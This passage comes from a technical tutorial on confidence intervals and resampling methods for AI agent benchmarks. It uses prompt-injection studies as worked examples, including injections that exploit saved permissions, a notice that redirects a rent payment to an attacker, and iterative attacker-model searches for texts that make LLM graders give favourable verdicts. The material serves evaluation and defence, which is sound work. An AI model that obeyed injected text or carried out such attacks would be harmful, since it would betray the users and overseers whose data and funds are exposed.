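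For most agent evaluations, 10,000 resamples is a sensible default. Maheshwari's 10,000 resamples of 27,000 trials took about 35 seconds, and a benchmark with a few hundred tasks should take less time. Running the code again with a second seed is an easy way to check whether 10,000 is enough. For a plain success rate on independent tasks, the binomial shortcut gives the exact bootstrap percentiles, so no resampling is needed.

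### Errors that remain at any B

Even with infinitely many resamples, agent A's accuracy interval would still run from 56.3% to 67.3%. Halving its width would take about 1,200 tasks. The limits of a small sample are most obvious when an event never occurs in it, because no resample can then contain the event either. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), a test of how vision-language models choose physical experiments, used 2,000 resamples and warns that an interval from 0 to 0 does not prove that the true rate is zero.

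A large B also gives a precise but wrong interval if the bootstrap resamples the wrong unit. Maheshwari's trials included groups from the same video, so their results were not independent. For the best model, resampling single trials gave a half-width of 0.53 points, while resampling whole videos gave 1.12. That difference of 0.59 points at each end is about twenty times the effect of changing the seed at B = 10,000. Agent benchmarks with many tasks on each website have the same problem. If they cover only a few sites, there are also few distinct resamples to draw.

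Resampling can't show how an agent would respond to attacks the benchmark leaves out. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples to compare attack success rates, and redraws both the attack runs and the test items. The three attackers stay fixed, so the intervals don't cover how a fourth might perform. Minder and colleagues likewise state that their intervals leave out errors by the language model that judged whether each attack succeeded. If a judge regularly overlooks successful attacks, or if the benchmark's attacks are weaker than those real attackers use, the attack success rate will be too low in the original sample and, on average, just as low in the resamples.

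## How reliable the intervals are with few tasks or few successful attacks

The standard formula and the bootstrap both estimate variation from the observed results, so both can be inaccurate when there are few results or nearly all are the same. Bowyer and colleagues measured this error with simulated benchmarks, where researchers set the true score and can check whether an interval contains it.

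### Coverage with 100 questions or fewer

Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. Draw 100 true success rates at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely.
2. For each true rate, generate 200 sets of independent pass-or-fail results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions.
3. Compute intervals for all 80,000 datasets by several methods, with 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap.
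4. Count how often each method's intervals contain the true rate.

Formula and bootstrap intervals both contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level. At 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Both kinds of interval were also wider than necessary for how often they contained the true rate. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval came close to the stated level even on small datasets. Five repeats with new random seeds gave almost the same results.

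The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, and coverage varies widely with the true rate. With 100 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the binomial distribution gives the formula a coverage of 94%. With a true rate of 1%, coverage is 63%, mainly because 37% of samples contain no successes and produce an interval of zero width. In real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula gave some models an interval of zero width and others an interval that extended below 0% or above 100%.

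Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard formula is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and they deliberately name no cutoff. The alternatives are about as easy to compute and do no worse on large samples, so an evaluator who uses them doesn't have to make that judgment. This argument is convincing for a plain success rate, since a Wilson interval takes one line of code.

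Another objection is that Bayesian intervals depend on a prior. The main experiment favoured them because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small datasets, but this problem shrank quickly as the datasets grew. Their coverage generally stayed at least as good as the formula's. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good results don't depend on this choice.

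### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

Suppose k of n attack attempts succeed, so that p̂ = k/n. The standard formula calculates the standard error from p̂, which makes it too small whenever p̂ happens to be too close to zero. The **Wilson interval**, which dates from 1927, uses the standard error that each possible true rate p would produce. It includes every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p) / n )

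where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the two endpoints:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For agent A's 24 successful attacks in 300, the interval is centred on 8.5% with a half-width of 3.1 points, so it runs from 5.4% to 11.6%. It extends further above the observed 8% than below it, as a good interval for a low rate should.

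The **Clopper-Pearson interval** works directly with binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Spreadsheets can find both limits with the beta distribution:

lower = BETA.INV(0.025, k, n − k + 1)

upper = BETA.INV(0.975, k + 1, n − k)

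If k is zero, the lower limit is 0%. Coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95% when attempts are independent, but it is often higher, so the intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval for this reason.

The **Beta interval** is Bayesian. If every true rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test, the distribution of plausible rates afterwards is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). The interval runs between its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles:

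lower = BETA.INV(0.025, k + 1, n − k + 1)

upper = BETA.INV(0.975, k + 1, n − k + 1)

The table compares the methods on agent A's attack success rate and on the WASP result in which one attack in 84 succeeded.

| Method | 24 of 300 (8%) | 1 of 84 (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 5.0% to 11.3% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Wilson | 5.4% to 11.6% | 0.2% to 6.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 5.2% to 11.7% | 0.03% to 6.5% |
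| Beta, uniform prior | 5.4% to 11.6% | 0.3% to 6.4% |

With 24 successes, the choice of method changes each endpoint by less than half a percentage point. With one success, the bootstrap's upper limit is little more than half that of the other methods. Its lower limit is 0%, even though the true rate can't be zero because an attack succeeded.

For small samples, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests), uses Wilson intervals because success rates near 0% or 100% are common in this field. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, reports Clopper-Pearson intervals, including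 for its tests on agents.

### Coverage with 300 tasks

Bowyer and colleagues tested nothing larger than 100 questions, although their title warns against the standard formula below "a few hundred" data points. The binomial distribution gives the answer for 300 independent tasks. Averaged over all true rates from 0% to 100%, the formula's coverage rises to about 94%, which is close enough for most purposes. At low true rates it is still poor:

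| True rate | Standard formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| 8% | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| 1% | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 93% | 98% |

The percentile bootstrap does no better when the true attack success rate is 0.5%, where its coverage is 77%. In 22% of samples no attack succeeds, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate.

A sample of 300 is therefore large enough for agent A's task accuracy and nearly large enough for its attack success rate, but too small for an agent against which attacks almost never succeed. Coverage depends more on the count of the rarer outcome than on the number of tasks. With three successful attacks in 300, for example, the formula gives a lower limit below zero.

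Coverage can also change abruptly with a small change in the true rate. Brown and colleagues call the formula's coverage "chaotic" and the usual textbook advice on when it is safe "misleading and defective". With 300 tasks, the formula's coverage is 94% at a true rate of 0.98% but 80% at a true rate of 1%. Samples with exactly one success are common at these rates, and their intervals have an upper limit of 0.986%, so they include 0.98% but not 1%. An evaluator doesn't know the true rate, so they can't tell which side of such a jump applies.

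### When no attack succeeds

It is common for no attacks to succeed against a strong defence. Every resample then contains only failed attacks, so the percentile interval runs from 0% to 0%, however many resamples are drawn.

The other bootstrap intervals fail as well. The basic interval is also 0% to 0%, and bootstrap-t and BCa both require dividing zero by zero. The standard formula gives 0% ± 0. An agent that completes every task has the same problem, with an interval from 100% to 100%.

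A useful upper limit comes from considering how often a vulnerable agent would pass the test by luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of n attempts succeeds, the **rule of three** puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 attempts without a success, the upper limit is 1%.

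The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, which leaves the whole 5% above it. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the 3 becomes about 3.7. The other methods also reduce to short formulas when k is zero:

- Clopper-Pearson: 1 − 0.025^(1/n)
- Wilson: z² / (n + z²)
- Beta with a uniform prior: 1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

| Attempts without a success | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Beta | Rule of three (one-sided) |
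|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

On WASP, none of 21 attacks succeeded against the web-agent defence *Prismata* (2026), which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. To show that its attack success rate is below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, even by the more lenient one-sided standard.

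The prior matters more for zero successes than for 24. With the Jeffreys prior, the upper limit for 0 of 300 drops from 1.2% to about 0.8%, because this prior puts more weight on very low rates. A report that uses a Bayesian interval for a zero result should therefore name the prior. Clopper-Pearson is a sensible default for security claims because it needs no prior and its coverage is never below the stated level when attempts are independent.

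### Zeros in published results

*MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models could click the right buttons in medical imaging software. The benchmark has 216 tasks of two or three steps each, and one wrong click fails the task. Six models completed no tasks, and a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples gave each an interval of [0.00, 0.00]. Shakeel and colleagues take these intervals as "confirming" that such models fail "regardless of sampling variation".

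When a model fails all 216 tasks, the bootstrap interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 0%, because every resample contains only failures. This doesn't show that the model's long-run success rate is zero. A model that completed 1% of such tasks in the long run would still fail all 216 about 11% of the time. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0% to 1.7%, so it includes that rate.

Other results in *MedSPOT* also suggest that some of the true rates are above zero. One of the six models, Mistral-3, got the first click right on 6% of tasks. If it did equally well on the second click, it would complete about 0.4% of two-step tasks, and almost half the time it would complete none out of 216. The conclusion that these models are useless for the job still holds, since a completion rate of 1.7% would also be far too low to be useful. In a security test, however, the difference between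 0% and 1.7% could matter, because an attacker can often try many times.

*When Consent Outlives Context* treats a zero result more carefully. Its agents keep permissions that a user approved during earlier, harmless tasks, and an injection can later exploit them without triggering a new approval request. The study ran 508 AgentDojo attack cases on six models, with saved permissions from up to 64 earlier tasks. With no saved permissions, no attack succeeded on any model. The table gives the increase in attack success rate after 64 earlier tasks, with intervals from 2,000 resamples.

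| Model | Increase (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1 | 30.6 to 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9 | 23.6 to 32.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.5 | 19.5 to 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4 | 7.8 to 15.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4 | 0.0 to 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | Degenerate |

A distribution is degenerate when all its values are the same. The researchers explain that no attack on Claude succeeded with or without saved permissions, so they report the zero as an observation instead of giving an uninformative interval.

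An upper limit would have been even more useful. If the 508 cases were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7%. This margin matters because, after 64 earlier tasks, Claude attempted the attacker's action once and the saved permissions allowed it, although the action didn't achieve the attacker's goal. Llama's interval also calls for caution because it is based on a handful of successful attacks.

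*Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a model to write injections, reports Wilson intervals on AgentDojo even for attacks that never succeeded. Two older attack templates each failed in all 144 attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper reports both success rates as 0.00% with an interval from 0.00% to 2.60%, so 144 attempts can't rule out a rate of 2%.

Some scores have no good interval when there are few events. *Confidently Wrong* reports the severity of the attacks that a detector misses, but omits both this score and its interval for detectors with fewer than ten misses. Omitting a plain attack success rate for the same reason would be a mistake, because the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals work with any number of successes, including zero.

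### Attempts that are not independent

All these limits assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 60 different attacks five times each, and the agent always responds to the same attack in the same way. The 300 attempts then contain only 60 independent results. If none succeeds, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 6.0%, rather than the 1.2% it would be for 300 independent attempts.

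*The Great Pretender* calculates its Wilson intervals from 5,000 results, using 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. If the seed made no difference to whether a prompt worked, the correct sample size would be 1,000, and the intervals would be less than half as wide as they should be. But outcomes do vary from run to run, which is the subject of the study, so the correct sample size is probably between 1,000 and 5,000. For a result of zero successes, the upper limit is then between 0.07% and 0.37%.

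In *Cortex*, a report on a control layer for coding agents, Dinu and Zeba (2026) warn that correlated attempts weaken the interpretation of Wilson intervals. They add that a zero-width bootstrap interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty, even when the bootstrap resamples whole cases with all their attempts. In their own data, four of the five agent configurations refused neither of two harmless requests, which gives each a Wilson interval of 0% to 65.76% for its refusal rate.

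Tasks that share a website or an injection can be correlated in the same way as repeated runs. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small datasets with groups of related questions, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

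## Choosing what to resample: attempts, tasks and injections

If a task is far too hard for an agent, three runs of it will probably all fail, and the second and third failures add little information. Similarly, if the agent finishes a user task without opening the email that contains the attacker's text, ten different injections into that email will all fail for the same reason. A bootstrap that resamples these results individually, as if they were independent, makes the confidence interval too narrow.

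### Correlation within a task

The **intra-cluster correlation**, written ρ, measures how alike results from the same group are. When the groups are tasks, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

When ρ = 1, every run of a task has the same outcome, so one run per task is enough, while at ρ = 0 the choice of task doesn't affect the outcome and every run counts as an independent observation.

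With m results per task, the variance of the overall score is larger than it would be for independent results. The ratio between the two is the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 stands for a result's own variance, and each of the m − 1 other results from the same task adds ρ. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

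*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests office agents on simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. Its pilot found a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task. With three runs per task, that gives a design effect of 1 + 2 × 0.48 = 1.96, so the correct standard error is 1.4 times the naive one. If agent A from the earlier example attempted its 300 tasks three times each and still completed 62%, the naive standard error would be 1.6 points and the correct one 2.3. The 900 attempts would give about as much information as 459 independent ones.

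The design effect grows with the number of attempts per task. The pilot made 30 attempts at each of 40 tasks, which gives a design effect of 14.9. Its 1,200 attempts therefore held about as much information on the average score as 80 independent ones.

### Miller's clustered standard error

The design effect assumes groups of equal size and a known correlation. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which needs neither because it takes the correlation directly from the results:

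SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of results and s̄ is their average. The sum covers every ordered pair of different results, s and s′, from the same group. A pair adds to the sum when both results are above average or both are below, and subtracts when one is above and the other below. If results within groups are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

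An almost identical version is easier to calculate by hand. For each group c, add up how far its results are from the overall average and call the total D_c. Then:

SE_clustered ≈ √( Σ D_c² ) / n

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks three times each and completes them 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. The average is 50%, or 1.5 successes per task, so the four totals are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Their squares add up to 5, and √5/12 is 18.6 points. The ordinary formula gives 14.4. (Four tasks are far too few for a real evaluation.)

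When every task has the same number of runs, the evaluator can get nearly the same answer by averaging each task's runs and applying the ordinary formula to the task averages, with n as the number of tasks.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. MGSM is the closest parallel to one user task with ten injections, and its ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28. Because the ratios vary so widely, the correlation is worth measuring in each benchmark.

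### Drawing whole tasks

The bootstrap can account for correlation if the computer draws whole tasks and keeps all of each task's results together. Li and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Score each attempt as 1 or 0.
2. Average the scores for each task.
3. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, with replacement, and average their task scores.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the percentile interval.

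In the main study, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 20 ordinary office tasks five times each and succeeded in 63% of attempts. Resampling tasks gives a confidence interval of 42% to 82%. If the 100 attempts were independent, the interval would be about 54% to 72%. The difference in width implies a correlation of almost 0.9 between attempts at the same task, well above the pilot's 0.48, so Opus must have passed or failed most tasks consistently. Using the pilot's correlation would have made the interval too narrow.

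*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) compared intervals from resampling whole tasks with intervals that treat attempts as independent. It tested 16 small models on 15 tasks, such as cleaning a public-transport timetable, with five attempts per task. The intervals from resampling tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide. One model with 4 billion parameters passed 58 of 75 attempts, or 77.3%. Resampling tasks gives an interval from 57.3% to 93.3%, while the Wilson interval, which treats attempts as independent, runs from 66.7% to 85.3%.

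Resampling whole tasks doesn't solve the problem of rare outcomes. The best model in the study passed 74 of 75 attempts, and resampling tasks gives an interval from 96% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which wrongly assumes that attempts are independent, is wider and starts at 92.8%. About 36% of the resamples leave out the only task with a failure. A more cautious summary would be that the model passed every attempt on 14 of 15 tasks, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for that share runs from 68% to 99.8%.

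### 10,471 tests from 97 tasks

The ratio of results to tasks can be much higher than five to one. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 user tasks to measure defences that sit between an agent and its tools and allow or block each proposed action. AgentDojo's main attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence, so attack success rates couldn't distinguish the defences. They instead tested each defence on actions the agent might have taken.

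In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct action changes scheduled payment 7 to the new amount. An injection in the same notice instructs the agent to redirect payment 6 to the attacker. Both actions use the same tool, so a defence that checks only the tool's name can't tell them apart. Sharma and colleagues generated many such actions for each task, labelled each as needed or unneeded, and tested the defence on them at different points in the task. In 9,039 of the 10,471 tests, the defence should refuse the action.

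The main score is leakage, the share of unneeded actions that the defence allows. More harmful actions get larger weights, from 1 for a reversible action such as reading a file to 27 for an irreversible one that involves money or other people. Leakage is not an attack success rate, because it doesn't require an attack to deceive an agent.

Sharma and colleagues calculated the intervals by drawing 97 tasks with replacement, recalculating leakage from all their tests, and repeating this 2,000 times. They resampled whole tasks because a defence answers all of a task's tests from the same task description, and often from a single policy that a language model wrote for that task, so one mistake in the policy can produce dozens of wrong answers. They also recalculated leakage from random subsets of each task's tests. The score barely changed once they used more than a quarter of the tests, so the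 remaining tests added little new information.

They then ran each defence three times on identical input. In all of these results, Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions or wrote the policy.

| Defence | Leakage in the main run | 95% interval from drawing tasks | Leakage in three runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 6.2% to 10.4% | 8.1%, 6.2%, 7.2% | 1.0 |
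| CaMeL | 9.0% | 4.8% to 13.8% | 9.0%, 8.3%, 7.6% | 0.7 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 6.9% to 14.0% | 10.3%, 10.4%, 10.5% | 0.1 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 7.1% to 15.6% | 11.1%, 13.6%, 9.6% | 2.0 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 26.1% to 34.4% | 30.1%, 30.9%, 30.3% | 0.4 |

The average over three runs puts the defences in the same order as the main run, but in a single run, defences next to each other in the ranking can swap places. AC4A leaked more than Progent on average, yet its third run leaked less than any of Progent's. Progent's score was steady, but only because changes in individual answers happened to cancel out, since two of its runs gave different answers on 5% to 8% of actions.

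When Sharma and colleagues rephrased all the user requests, Permission Assistant's leakage fell by 1.5 points. It had also fallen by 1.9 points when they repeated the original requests unchanged, so the 1.5-point drop can't be attributed to the new wording.

### When every user task meets every injection

Each AgentDojo attack result belongs to both a user task and an injection, and resampling user tasks accounts only for the first grouping. The 2024 workspace suite pairs 40 user tasks with 6 injections, giving 240 results. Each result shares its user task with 5 others and its injection with 39 others. If the agent always refuses one injection's goal, all 40 attacks using that injection fail for the same reason.

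A simple model of such a table splits each result into four parts: the overall rate, an effect of the user task, an effect of the injection, and a remainder. If the last three have variances V_U, V_I and V_R, then with R user tasks and C injections:

variance of the attack success rate = V_U/R + V_I/C + V_R/(R × C)

The middle term is often the largest, because V_I is divided by only six. *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) shows that resampling individual results divides all three variances by roughly R × C. In the workspace suite, this understates the variance from user tasks by a factor of about 6 and the variance from injections by a factor of about 40.

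The pigeonhole bootstrap draws rows and columns separately:

1. Arrange the results in a table, with one row per user task and one column per injection.
2. Draw R rows with replacement.
3. Draw C columns with replacement, without regard to which rows came up.
4. Keep every result where a drawn row and a drawn column meet. If a row came up twice and a column three times, their shared result counts six times.
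5. Calculate the attack success rate from these results, and repeat B times.

AgentDojo has four suites, so an evaluator who wants to keep them fixed would do this separately within each and then combine the results.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose that attacks in the workspace suite succeed half the time, and that V_U is 0.03, V_I is 0.07 and V_R is 0.15. (These invented values add up to 0.25, the variance of one pass-or-fail result at 50%.) The typical standard errors would be:

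| What the computer draws | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Single results | 3.1 |
| User tasks, each with all its injections | 3.7 |
| Injections, each with all their user tasks | 10.1 |
| User tasks and injections (pigeonhole) | 11.0 |
| True value for new user tasks and new injections | 11.4 |

Drawing only user tasks is appropriate if the claim is about these six attacker goals, and 3.7 points is then the right figure. A claim about attacker goals in general needs the pigeonhole interval, which is three times as wide. In this example, adding injections would help more than adding user tasks. Doubling the user tasks to 80 would lower the true standard error only from 11.4 to 11.1 points, while doubling the injections to 12 would lower it to 8.3.

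The pigeonhole bootstrap is only approximate. Owen reports that Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for such data, even for the variance of the overall average in a complete table with constant variances. In large tables, the pigeonhole method counts the remainder's variance about three times. A user task's average over its injections depends partly on luck, and drawing rows counts this luck as a real difference between tasks. Drawing columns does the same for injections. The interval is therefore slightly too wide, which Owen considers acceptable.

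With only six injections, a second error narrows the interval, opposing the first. The observed injections vary less around their own average than around the true one, so the bootstrap captures only about five-sixths of V_I. In the example, this outweighs the extra width and gives a standard error of 11.0 points instead of 11.4. Owen mentions a possible correction for large tables, which subtracts twice the variance from drawing single results. Here it would lower the standard error to 10.1, further from 11.4.

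Owen developed the method for data such as Netflix's 100 million film ratings, which cover thousands of customers and thousands of films. It is less reliable for a benchmark with only six injections, but still far better than resampling individual results.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the chance selection of tasks data noise, and the variation between an agent's runs on the same task prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total. With N tasks and K runs of each:

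SE = √( (V_task + V_run/K) / N )

More runs reduce only the second term. For agent A at 62% accuracy and with the pilot correlation of 0.48, the formula gives:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 300 | Unlimited | 1.9 |
| 900 | 1 | 1.6 |

If new tasks are available, 900 attempts are best used on 900 different tasks. Repeating tasks is still useful when there are no new ones, and it is the only way to measure how much the agent's results vary on the same task.

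Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this inconsistency by testing three models, each with two sets of agent software and two sampling settings, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from GitHub. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories, or full records of an agent's attempt at a problem. The gap between a combination's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation across its runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

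Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Small rounding differences in the computation can still change a word, which affects everything after it. Two runs of the same model on the same problem were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

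Average scores can hide much of the variation between attempts. One agent solved 34.4% of problems in a typical run, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. The same pattern in attack results would matter a great deal, since an attacker who can try five times needs only one success.

### What a standard deviation over three runs leaves out

Many papers report an average over three runs, followed by "±" and the standard deviation between runs. The standard deviation measures how much the score varies between runs on one fixed set of tasks. Suppose an agent always passes the same 50 of 100 tasks. Its standard deviation over three runs is zero, but Wang points out that its score on another 100 tasks from the same population would typically differ by about 5 points.

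Progent comes close to this extreme. Its leakage had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs, but its interval from resampling tasks extends more than three points in each direction. The standard deviation over runs therefore greatly understates the uncertainty for new tasks.

Running an agent more times on the same problems doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. An agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of 500 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points across ten runs. The standard error of that average is about 0.3 points for the same 500 problems, but about 1.8 points for new problems of the same kind, if the problems are independent. Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, but this applies only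 to improvement on those 500 problems.

Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation well. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. Even when the tasks are fixed, the agent's long-run score falls within one observed standard deviation of the three-run average only 77% of the time.

Wang accepts that the standard deviation over runs is the right measure when only the tested questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions. This case corresponds to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

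A bootstrap that resamples tasks from a single run already includes variation in task difficulty and in the agent's luck on each attempt, because each task's result reflects both. Adding the standard deviation between runs would therefore count the luck twice. The bootstrap does not include variation from anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a faulty tool server, and only repeated runs can reveal that variation.

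Run-to-run variation, or prediction noise, matters more when comparing two models on the same tasks, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and much of the data noise cancels out. Wang compared many pairs of models this way and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from data noise on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging over several runs is therefore much more useful for such a comparison than for estimating a single agent's score.

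### Randomness in the attacker's search

The attacks discussed so far are fixed texts, but many evaluations use a language model to search for attacks that work. A second search might find better or worse ones. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* measures this variation. It tests attacks on language models that grade answers rather than on agents, but its method also applies to agents.

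In each search, an attacker model writes a text intended to make the grader give a favourable verdict. The researchers try the text on 20 items, then send the attacker model the success rate and a few of the grader's replies, and it writes a new version. After seven rounds, they test the search's best text on 60 different items, because a text chosen for its success on the first 20 may have succeeded partly by luck. Three attacker models each run six searches, giving 18 searches for every grader and prompt design.

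The results form another table, with searches as rows and items as columns. The study's bootstrap resamples both the searches and the items, which makes it a pigeonhole bootstrap. It keeps the three attacker models fixed.

When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers with the simplest prompt, the attacks succeeded 28% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 36 points between the 18 searches. If all 1,080 results were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Accounting for the variation between searches alone, it is about 8.5 points, six times as high. An evaluation with only one search can't measure this variation, however many tasks it includes.

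The average over searches may also be the wrong target, because a real attacker can run several searches and keep the best result. The researchers therefore report the 75th percentile of the 18 searches, which was 43% for the same grader and prompt, as well as the average. They avoided the maximum because one lucky search could determine it. Even the 75th percentile is much less certain than the average. Placing the untrusted answer inside a simulated tool result raised the average success rate by 32 points (interval 13 to 50) and the 75th percentile by 54 points (interval 7 to 84).

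## Grouping tasks by website

Tasks on the same website share a layout, a login page and the places where an attacker can post text, so an agent's results on them tend to be alike. Suppose agent A's 186 completed tasks divide among the five websites like this:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 47 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 186 of 300 |
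| Task accuracy | 78.3% | 71.7% | 63.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% | 62% |

If the agent were equally good on every site, chance would produce differences this large in fewer than one benchmark in a thousand. Some sites are clearly harder for agent A than others, so five different sites could have given a noticeably different score. Whether the confidence interval should account for this variation between sites depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

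### These five sites, or websites in general?

If a company's agent will only ever use these five sites, the sites are fixed, and the interval only needs to cover how results would vary with other tasks on them. If customers will use the agent on thousands of sites, the five are a small sample, and the interval also has to cover how results would vary if other sites had been picked.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that whether to cluster depends on how researchers collected the data. The paper calls two habits common among economists misconceptions: clustering whenever results within a group are correlated, and clustering whenever it makes the standard error larger. If researchers draw their sample at random from the whole population of interest, the ordinary standard error is correct even when results within a group are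 very similar. Clustering then makes the interval too wide, "possibly by a wide margin".

In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with a simulated population of ten million units in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They drew 10,000 random samples, each about 1% of the population. Intervals from the ordinary standard error contained the true average effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was about seven times as large, and its intervals contained the true average effect every time. But if they had sampled 100 groups from a population of 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been correct. Researchers can't tell from the sample whether the population contains other groups, so they have to know this from the study's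 design.

There are also cases in between. The usual clustered standard error assumes that the sampled groups are a tiny share of all the groups that matter, and Abadie and colleagues show that it can be far too large when the share is substantial. For a plain average over G sites with m tasks each, a standard formula from survey sampling covers the whole range:

SE² = (1 − q) × V_site / G + V_task / (G × m)

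Here q is the share of all relevant sites that the benchmark includes, V_site is the variance of the agent's true accuracy between sites, and V_task is the average variance of results within a site. For agent A, the estimates are 0.015 for V_site and 0.224 for V_task.

| The claim covers | q | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Only these five sites | 1 | 2.7 |
| Ten sites, of which the benchmark has a random five | 0.5 | 4.8 |
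| Thousands of similar sites | Close to 0 | 6.2 |

The formula assumes that sites are sampled at random, but benchmark designers tend to choose sites that are popular or easy to copy. A claim about websites in general therefore depends partly on a judgment that the chosen sites are typical.

It is often better to limit a claim to the websites tested. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that check whether a web agent has finished its job, using 97 tasks on four web services. Its bootstrap resamples families of related tasks but not the services, so the intervals are of little use for predicting how the programs would do on a fifth service. This design is reasonable because four services are too few to estimate performance on a new one.

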